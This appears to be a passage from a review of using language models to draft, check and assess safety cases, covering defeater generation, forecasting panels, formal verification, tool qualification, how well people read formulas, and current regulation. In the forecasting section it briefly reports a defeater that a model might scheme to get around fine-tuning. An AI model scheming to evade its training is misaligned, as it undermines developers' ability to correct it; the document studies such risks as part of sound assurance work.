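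Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026), in *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis*, tested whether a program can tell human-written cases from machine-written ones. Their classifiers, which use both the text and the links between claims, reached an F1 score of about 0.94, where 1 means no false alarms and no misses. This is less impressive than it looks because the collection contains 217 machine-written cases and only 46 human ones, so a program that always answered "machine" would be right 83% of the time. Also, 39 of the human cases concern drones and have a different format from the rest, which may have made them easier to recognise. Even a perfect classifier of this kind would not show whether a case's argument was good.

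They also compared drafts by GPT-4o with human versions and concluded that the model reproduced content better than structure. It recovered 99% of the human elements in one collection and 75% in the other, but the F1 scores for links were only 0.18 and 0.50. However, their published formula pairs elements without requiring a minimum similarity, so a long enough draft can score 100% whatever it contains. GPT-4o's drafts averaged 16 elements to the human versions' 12 in the first collection, and 17 to 24 in the second, which could explain most of the difference between 99% and 75%. Wrong pairs would also lower the scores for links. In addition, GPT-4o added the links after the text was finished, because earlier researchers had published only the text. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would build an argument from scratch.

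### Finding defeaters

A model can also look for reasons why an argument might fail, called defeaters. In an experiment by Viger and colleagues, GPT-4 wrote 172 defeaters for parts of two real safety cases, those for a car's adaptive cruise control and the Large Hadron Collider's protection system. Each defeater had to include what was wrong, where in the argument the problem lay and why it mattered. Two reviewers scored each of these three elements as 0 (missing or unsuitable), 1 (generic) or 2 (specific and reasonable).

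The typical weakness was vagueness. One defeater was that the effectiveness of the cruise control's radar and machine learning was "uncertain". It received a 1 for identifying what was wrong and a 0 for identifying where. For the emergency brake, "the detector may be unreliable" would be equally unhelpful. Engineers could investigate a more specific defeater, such as "the 30,000 demands came from the detector's own log, which omits the pedestrians it missed".

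The reviewers often disagreed about the scores. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, measured this with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

When scoring the reasons given in the cruise control defeaters, the reviewers agreed on 42 of 75 scores, or 56%. Two people who gave the same mix of scores at random would agree 57% of the time, so kappa was slightly below zero. Across all parts of both cases, kappa ranged from −0.02 to 0.44.

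Rohlinger and colleagues then trained classifiers to do the scoring. The training data came mainly from defeaters the reviewers agreed on, and the test data from those they disagreed on. The best combination reached an average F1 of 0.84, but a score appears to have counted as correct if it matched either reviewer. F1 fell to between 0.43 and 0.69 when the scores were compared with one reviewer at a time. The classifier gave top marks in 92% of its scores for what was wrong and why, compared with 55% and 68% for the two reviewers, so it would do little to filter out weak defeaters.

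They report that the classifier agreed with each reviewer more than the reviewers agreed with each other, but they had selected the test defeaters because the reviewers disagreed about them, so almost any third opinion would have done the same. The experiment still shows that there is no settled standard for a good defeater, and that a program can't learn one from two people who apply different standards.

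A more modest improvement is to record each defeater in full. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, propose a form for stating what the doubt is, who or what raised it, when, where it applies, why it matters and how the developers resolved it. They based the form on a review of 46 papers and tried it on two systems, but have not yet tested it with users. An auditor could use such records to find every defeater that a particular model raised and see which ones people dismissed, and why.

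### Judging a finished case

Yu and colleagues used language models to review safety cases. They collected review criteria from the literature, rewrote them as logical rules and put these rules in prompts. Four models reviewed cases from healthcare, cars and computing. DeepSeek-R1 gave the best reviews, followed by GPT-4.1. The models found some real problems, but they also reported others that did not exist and made comments too general to help a developer. Yu and colleagues concluded that people still have to refine the reviews.

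They rated the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness. These ratings don't measure the share of serious faults that a model misses, which is what an assessor most needs to know. Researchers could measure that share by planting faults in a sound case, for example by deleting the sideclaim about grip or citing a test of the wrong software version, and counting how many the model misses. An ordinary program can find some faults, such as a claim with no evidence, so the test should focus on faults that require understanding the text.

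In the Cyber Resilience Act project, Ikhwantri and colleagues trained a small language model to judge whether a piece of text supports the claim above it. Its best version was correct on 21 of 24 pairs of statements from an independent audit (88%), but with so few pairs, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 97%. Some of its training examples of "not supported" paired evidence with an unrelated claim, which is much easier to notice than evidence that is relevant but too weak.

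The owner of the wildfire product, who is also one of the paper's authors, reviewed a sample of the model's answers and judged 42% of those from the best version to be technically correct. This is hard to reconcile with 88% accuracy, although the owner may have marked some of the rest "unsure". To check whether the owner was biased, the researchers had a larger language model review the answers too. It accepted 25% of the best version's answers, and 11% of another version's where the owner had accepted 50%. The disagreement is large enough that at least one of the two reviewers must be unreliable, but the comparison isn't enough to tell which.

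### A panel of models that estimates probabilities

Some claims need a forecast, such as whether executives would take a dangerous AI model offline. Barrett and colleagues tried getting these forecasts from a panel of 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini. They gave the copies 40 different roles, such as economist or policy analyst. Each copy estimated a probability, received a summary of everyone's answers and estimated again. They stopped when the standard deviation of the estimates fell below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds. The final figure is a weighted average that gives more weight to copies that changed their answers less, so a copy that repeats a mistake has more influence than one that corrects it.

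Barrett and colleagues tested the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. All the questions were posted after the model's training data ended, so the model could not have memorised the outcomes. The panel was better calibrated than the human forecasters, meaning that its probabilities more closely matched how often the events happened, even though some of the human forecasts drew on more than six months of additional news.

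However, good calibration doesn't guarantee useful forecasts. If 40% of the events happened, a forecaster who answered "40%" every time would be perfectly calibrated but could never tell a likely event from an unlikely one. The panel tended to avoid extreme answers. When Barrett and colleagues asked it about eight defeaters in the cyberattack safety case, it put seven of them between 62% and 73%, although these ranged from undisclosed attacks to biased evaluators. It gave 19% to the eighth, that a model might scheme to get around fine-tuning.

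Ten repetitions gave similar results, with standard deviations of 4 to 7 points, so another assessor could reproduce the figures. But 50 copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes. A better validation would use questions closer to those in safety cases, such as whether a company met its own deadline for responding to a security flaw.

### NASA's objections and how far newer work answers them

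*Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Lehman, 2025) reviewed 14 works and found no good evidence that language models were fit for these jobs. Only eight of the works tested effectiveness. Some quizzed models on notation, although the answers are in online manuals. Some checked whether models could reproduce human-written arguments or defeaters, but the originals were small academic examples that may have been in the training data. Others compared models or prompts with each other, usually against the same sort of examples.

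Graydon and Lehman also argue that language models produce text without regard for whether it is true. They searched Google for safety cases for "PES", which in this field means programmable electronic systems. In the AI-written summary, PES meant personal protective equipment. The summary competently outlined a safety case and ended with advice about masks and gloves. A reader who didn't know the abbreviation might not have noticed the mistake.

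A safety case has value because somebody has looked hard for ways the system could fail. If a model writes the same sentences without that search, the document looks just as convincing but gives less reason to believe its conclusion. People are supposed to catch the model's errors, but supervising a model is a different task from writing an argument, and nobody has measured how well people do it. Supervising a model may also tempt them to think less. Graydon and Lehman suggest that a checklist of common defeaters might work just as well, and doubt that automation saves much money when the thinking is the expensive part.

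Newer work addresses some of these concerns. Fluent writing doesn't affect the result from a solver or proof checker, so the objection is much weaker where one of these tools decides whether the output is acceptable, though it still applies to the translation. Barrett and colleagues' forecasting questions and the confidential documents in the Cyber Resilience Act project also reduce the risk that a model is repeating its training data. The models in most of these studies are now old, and current ones are much more capable and would probably make fewer of the simple mistakes.

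The objection is also weaker for defeaters than for reviews, because a false defeater wastes an engineer's time, while a false "no problems found" could let a dangerous system through. A model that suggests further doubts is unlikely to make the case worse as long as engineers carry out their own hazard analysis as before. This no longer holds if managers cut that analysis because the model seems to cover it.

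Supervision remains an open problem as models improve, and could become harder, because reviewers who find a mistake in every fiftieth formula rather than every fifth may stop looking. None of the newer studies compares people who use a model with people who use a checklist or work unaided.

The time savings are uncertain too. In Yan and colleagues' robot studies, an expert could write a formal assertion by hand in minutes, so a model can save little time on each one. Carefully comparing the model's formula with the original sentence could take as long as writing it by hand. The main benefit may therefore go to engineers who can't write temporal logic, but they are also the least able to spot a wrong formula by reading it.

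## Whether auditors and regulators can rely on the result

Yu and colleagues point out that auditors usually know less about a system than its developers do. Auditors also see the result of a machine check only after the developers have chosen the formulas, models and numbers behind it. Whether auditors can rely on that result depends on what they have to read and how far they can trust the tools, models and assumptions in its trusted base.

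| Method | What it can express | What the tool does unaided | What the auditor must read | Trusted base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold on a measurement | One quantity and one limit | The comparison | One line | Measuring equipment, choice of limit |
| Statistical bound | A failure rate under stated conditions | The arithmetic | Test plan, operating profile, any prior beliefs | Test oracle, independent and representative tests |
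| Coverage figure | Which branches or situations the tests reached | The counting | List of targets, and what each test checked | Coverage tool, completeness of the list |
| Model checker | Order, timing and sometimes probability of events | The whole search, if time and memory allow | Formulas and system model | Tool, model, translation from English |
| Theorem prover | Almost anything mathematics can state | Short proofs, while people guide long ones | Definitions, assumptions and final theorem | Proof checker, definitions, assumptions |
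| Neural-network verifier | Limits on outputs for a range of inputs | The search, on networks of moderate size | Input range and property | Tool, treatment of rounding, label on the original image |
| Logic check of the argument | Which claims depend on which | The whole check | Every step and sideclaim | Checker, and the rules and descriptions people entered |
| Confidence calculation | Degrees of belief in claims | The arithmetic | Every input and combination rule | Assessors' judgement, choice of formula |

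### A threshold and a theorem

An auditor with no training in logic can confirm that the brake controller's longest measured delay, 0.08 seconds, is below the limit of 0.1 seconds. But a controller that sometimes takes 0.13 seconds could have produced the same test report if the longer delay did not occur during testing.

A theorem prover can establish much more. Isabelle and Lean can state claims about every possible function as well as every possible number. An engineer could therefore try to prove a theorem about every way in which the car's speed v might change over time t, in metres and seconds:

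if 0 ≤ v(t) ≤ 13.9 at all times, and v falls by at least 8 metres per second every second from t = 0.6 onwards, then ∫ v(t) dt < 25

The integral is the distance the car travels, and 13.9 metres per second is 50 km/h. The theorem seems to cover every starting speed and every pattern of uneven braking, which no number of test drives could do.

In this form, the theorem is true but applies to no car, because no function satisfies both conditions. If the speed kept falling by 8 metres per second every second, as the second condition requires, it would soon be negative, which violates the first condition. Lean would also accept a proof from the same conditions that the car stops within one metre. To repair the theorem, the engineer has to add "until the car stops" to the second condition.

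An auditor could easily overlook those missing words among hundreds of lines of definitions. Asking the engineers for a speed curve that satisfies all the conditions would help, because they would find that they couldn't supply one.

### What to examine after a pass

When CopilotVerifier succeeds, it prints a line such as "Proved 14 of 14 total goals". This shows only that the code matches the specification, which Scott and colleagues call verification. It doesn't show whether the specification enforces what people intended, which is a matter of validation.

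To validate a formula, the auditor first has to find out what each symbol means, such as "ped" in the brake's formulas. A recording that satisfies the formula and another that violates it can help.

The auditor also has to ask whether the model fits the system. *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011), a presentation on the supplement that became DO-333, explains that a formal model must be a conservative representation. Such a model must allow everything relevant that the real system can do, and it may allow more. The model that always gave the brake controller one step of 0.1 seconds was not conservative. If it had allowed one or two steps, the model checker would have found a counterexample to C6.

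Auditors need to check the input numbers just as carefully. Suppose a model checker proves that the car brakes in time on at least 99.98% of demands, using a miss rate of one in 10,000 for the detector. The auditor has to trace that rate to a test report and confirm that the tests used the current detector and that its developers didn't train it on the test recordings. The engineers also had to enter the upper bound on the miss rate from the tests, because the measured rate was zero and entering zero would have modelled a detector that never misses.

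### Qualifying a tool or checking its output

A faulty tool can give a wrong result even when the formula and model are correct. In aviation, developers who rely on a tool's output without checking it must qualify the tool by collecting evidence that it is dependable enough for its job. DO-330, a companion to DO-178C, explains how. *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), an advisory circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration, gives the tool qualification level (TQL) required for each use, with TQL-1 being the strictest.

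| What a faulty tool could do | Software level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an error into the aircraft's software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, when developers also use its result to reduce other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Miss an error, with no such reduction | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A model checker whose results replace other checks on level A software would therefore need TQL-4. Even this level is hard to achieve. Tinelli (2015) points out in *Issues, Challenges and Opportunities in the Qualification of Formal Method Tools* that such tools are complex enough to contain errors themselves and often depend on other people's tools.

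NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* presents a study from 2014 to 2016 that looked for an easier way to qualify such tools, using the open-source model checker Kind 2. Wagner, Mebsout and colleagues describe two case studies in *Qualification of a Model Checker for Avionics Software Verification*. In one, they prepared a qualification package for Kind 2 itself. In the other, Kind 2 produced a certificate with each result and a separate proof checker examined the certificate, so only the proof checker needs qualification.

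Here is how a certificate can work. Suppose the brake controller counts the steps since the detector's report in a variable c, which starts at 0. At each step it adds 1, unless c is 2, in which case it brakes and resets c to 0. The engineers want to prove that c never exceeds 5. Their certificate is the statement "c ≤ 2", and the checker has to confirm three facts:

- The statement is true at the start.
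- If it is true before a step, it is also true after the step.
- If it is true, c is at most 5.

The statement "c ≤ 5" would fail the second test, because a step from 5 leads to 6. The model checker may have to search for a long time to find a statement that passes all three tests, but a small program can run the tests quickly. If the model checker has a bug and produces a bad certificate, the small program rejects it.

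Isabelle and Lean apply the same idea to all their proofs. Each has a kernel, a relatively small part of the program that checks every step. An engineer, a search program or a language model can propose the proof, and the auditor doesn't have to trust any of them. Lean can also list the axioms behind a theorem, so the auditor can see whether someone assumed the hard part instead of proving it.

CopilotVerifier has a larger trusted base. It includes the compiler Clang, the translations that Scott and colleagues list, and Z3, the program that by default decides whether each goal is true. A wrong answer from Z3 could let a false goal pass. Certificates for Z3's answers would reduce this risk, and a compiler that has been proved correct could replace Clang.

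Checking a certificate can't reveal a wrong definition, an omission from the model or an input number taken from the wrong test. The worthless theorem about stopping distance would have a valid certificate. When NASA's engineers flew monitors on drones, they used randomised tests and measurements as well as proof, to show that the monitors wouldn't crash or use too much time or memory.

### How well people read formulas

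If a small program can check the proof, the auditor's main job is to judge the formula. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested how well people do this, using 62 adults, 13 of them familiar with formal methods. Participants read rules for a simulated game of capture the flag, written in signal temporal logic, the same logic as the brake's formulas. They had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win, whether some would lose, or whether no plan could obey them.

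Participants were right 45% of the time on average. Half the sets of rules were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time could expect to score 50%. Participants did better on valid rules than on invalid ones, and they were wrong more often than right when the rules allowed a loss. They were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Familiarity with formal methods helped somewhat, but replacing the formula with English text or a decision tree made no significant difference.

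These participants had only a short introduction to an unfamiliar task, so trained auditors might do much better. But Siu told MIT News that the rules were no longer than a paragraph, much shorter than those of any real system. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that described formal specifications as easy for people to interpret, and found that none had tested this on anyone but its authors.

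Earlier experiments had mixed results. Students of Z, a formal specification language, interpreted symbols correctly 89% of the time, logical implications 79% and incomplete operations 63%. In another experiment, trained users of Z sometimes fell back on everyday reasoning, especially when a formula referred to familiar things. People who knew linear temporal logic tended to translate formulas into English well, but made many mistakes when translating English into formulas.

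Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, studied a task closer to reviewing a machine's translation. They gave 86 Python programmers short functions, each with a formal statement about its result written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The programmers recognized 74% of the correct statements as correct but only 49% of the incorrect ones as incorrect, which is about chance. Their confidence was about four out of five in both cases.

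One incorrect statement in the paper is about a function that reports whether any two numbers in a list are close together. The statement requires the two numbers to have different values, when it should require them to have different positions in the list. It therefore rejects the right answer for a list that contains the same number twice and no other close pair.

English explanations of the statements did not help programmers overall. Poor explanations led to less accurate judgements than good ones, and made programmers more confident than they were with no explanation. An auditor who relies on a language model's paraphrase of a formula may therefore be worse off than one who has only the formula.

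We can use these results to estimate how much a reviewer's approval should raise our confidence in a formula. A reviewer who performed like these programmers would approve a correct statement with probability 0.74 and an incorrect one with probability 0.51. Good's measure of this evidence is log₁₀(0.74/0.51), or 0.16, which is less than the illustrative 0.26 for a signature on a checklist. If 90% of the formulas were correct, approval would raise our confidence in one of them from 90% to only 93%.

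Language models may be better readers. In *SaltBench* (2026), a model that hadn't written a set of Lean files was about 97% accurate at identifying which definitions each file used. It also made no mistakes in 137 scored answers about whether an output satisfied a specification. But these questions didn't test whether each specification was what its users wanted.

*Controlled Natural Language for Requirements Specification* (2026) describes restricted English as a compromise for customers and others who can't read logic. FRET takes this approach. The layout of the argument may matter too. According to Labunets, Massacci and Tedeschi, master's students understood security risks better from tables than from diagrams with icons.

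None of these experiments used a safety argument, so the comparison Graydon proposed in 2015, between formal and ordinary versions of the same argument, is still needed. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) outlines a useful design for a related experiment, planned but not yet run. Readers will answer questions about specifications, and one specification will contain a deliberately wrong clause to catch anyone who answers from memory.

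### What practitioners rely on

In *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases for an average of 16 years. All 19 had used review to gain confidence in a case, 12 had used defeaters and nine checklists. Only five described reviews that examined whether each argument step follows from its premises.

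One participant's organisation had already produced several safety cases when it first looked for defeaters. It found about 25 previously unnoticed problems, and roughly half were hard to fix. Participants also had difficulties with defeaters, such as knowing when to stop looking. Another participant thought people trusted peer review too much.

Thirteen of the 19 viewed numerical confidence negatively, and only one viewed it positively. They doubted that the methods worked and that experts could supply reliable inputs. One wondered how to defend a figure such as 86% to a regulator, and another asked whom to trust when two assessors chose different numbers. Some thought "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number", because engineers are used to trusting numbers.

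Only two participants had used a numerical method on a real system. One liked it, and the other's opinion was unclear. Almost all the distrust therefore comes from people who had not used one on a real system, although distrust may be why they never tried. The researchers recruited participants from their own professional networks, mostly in North America, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

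Fourteen participants used the results of confidence assessment, numerical or not, to communicate with others, but only six used them to support a decision to deploy a system. More than half named extra work and poor guidance as barriers. Even so, 16 thought some form of confidence assessment should be mandatory or recommended.

Diemert and colleagues also compare their results with five surveys from 2008 to 2022, none of which focused on how practitioners assess confidence. Practitioners in the 2012 survey rarely used structured notations such as GSN, but 17 of the 19 in the 2024 interviews had used one. Structured arguments seem to have spread much further than methods for calculating confidence in them.

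### Misleading numbers and misleading words

Bloomfield and Rushby use the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 as an example of misplaced trust in numbers. Engineers worried that rubber seals in the booster rockets would not work properly in the cold, but managers relied on risk figures that did not reflect this doubt. Richard Feynman, a physicist who served on the commission of inquiry, reported that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in 100,000, while working engineers put it at about one in 100. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

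Words can mislead people just as badly. Before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, American military planners gave it a "fair chance" of success. The phrase's author reportedly meant odds of three to one against, but others took it as encouragement, a misunderstanding that a number would have prevented.

Challenger is also a weaker argument against calculation than it appears, because a better calculation would have supported the engineers' doubts. The night before the launch, engineers and managers discussed the temperatures of earlier flights with damaged seals, which showed no clear pattern. They did not compare them with the temperatures of flights without damage. When the commission made that comparison, it found that every launch below 61°F (16°C) had damaged at least one seal, compared with four of the 21 warmer launches.

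An auditor therefore needs to see the reasons for doubt next to the number, and a probability range next to a phrase such as "high confidence". Barrett and colleagues consider numerical confidence useful for comparisons even if its absolute value is unreliable. If the engineers calculate confidence for two versions of the brake with the same method and assessors, they could use a fall in confidence to decide where to look, but not to judge whether 71% is enough.

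### What the rules accept

Most current rules use numbers and accept proofs as evidence, but leave the overall decision to people:

| Rule | Role of numbers | Role of proofs | What decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C with DO-333 | Required test coverage | Can replace some tests | Regulator's judgement that the evidence meets every objective |
| IEC 61508 (industrial systems) | Target failure rates | Highly recommended for the most critical software | Independent assessor's judgement |
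| ISO 26262 (cars) | Targets for hardware faults | Recommended for the more critical software | Reviewers' and assessors' judgement |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (AI in cars) | Targets that the developer derives | Optional | Judgement of the assurance argument |
| UL 4600 (autonomous products) | Indicators and thresholds that the developer chooses | Optional | Independent assessor's judgement |
| European aviation guidance on machine learning | Performance targets and bounds | One possible source of evidence | Regulator's judgement |
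| US medical-device guidance | Test results and acceptance criteria | Optional | Regulator's judgement, or a number for changes approved in advance |
| California's SB 53 (frontier AI) | Thresholds that the developer chooses | No special role | Developer's judgement, which the state can check |

In aviation, the FAA describes DO-178C as an acceptable way to show compliance, but not the only one. A developer who chooses it should satisfy every objective for the software's level and give the regulator the supporting data on request. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, the European equivalent of the FAA's guidance, also calls for developers to satisfy every objective. DO-333, which must be used with DO-178C, lets developers replace some tests with formal analysis, but not all. NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies* came from a 2012 project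 to give developers and regulators worked examples, because NASA expected them to need more guidance than DO-333 contains.

Hardware wears out and breaks at rates that engineers can estimate, so IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 set numerical targets for it. ISO 26262 recommends a single-point fault metric of at least 90% for one level of risk and 99% for the highest. The underwater vehicle's 93.4% would meet the first target but not the second. For software, both standards list methods by level of risk, and no calculation converts the use of those methods into a failure rate.

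ISO 26262 also requires a safety case (Hobbs, 2015, *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*). ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends this approach to AI in cars. It calls for an argument that the AI meets its safety requirements but sets no universal limit on its error rate.

In its 2024 guidance on aviation machine-learning systems that assist people or work with them, EASA asks for quantified bounds on how well a model's performance carries over from its training data to new data. The regulator still has to judge whether the data represent real operation, because the bounds depend on it.

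Under American guidance on medical devices, a numerical test result can be enough to allow a change to an AI model if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved the test and the required result in advance. The manufacturer sets these out in a predetermined change control plan, along with the changes it intends to make. Once the plan is approved, it can make those changes without a new application as long as they pass the tests. The FDA has also recommended safety cases for infusion pumps, which deliver drugs to patients.

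Rules for frontier AI models leave much more to the developer. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, but it does not require a safety case. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that companies design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies have the power to verify what the companies report. It describes SB 53 as a first step and recommends that California strengthen its capacity for evaluating AI.

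Developers have not settled on a common form of evidence either. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), several leading companies refer to safety cases in their frameworks, but few use them, and experts disagree about whether they suit general-purpose AI. Even leading companies often have no system for connecting incidents to their safety documents, and evaluation reports leave out details needed to interpret the results. Software could check the arithmetic in such a report, but a regulator would have to ask the company for the missing details before judging what the results mean.
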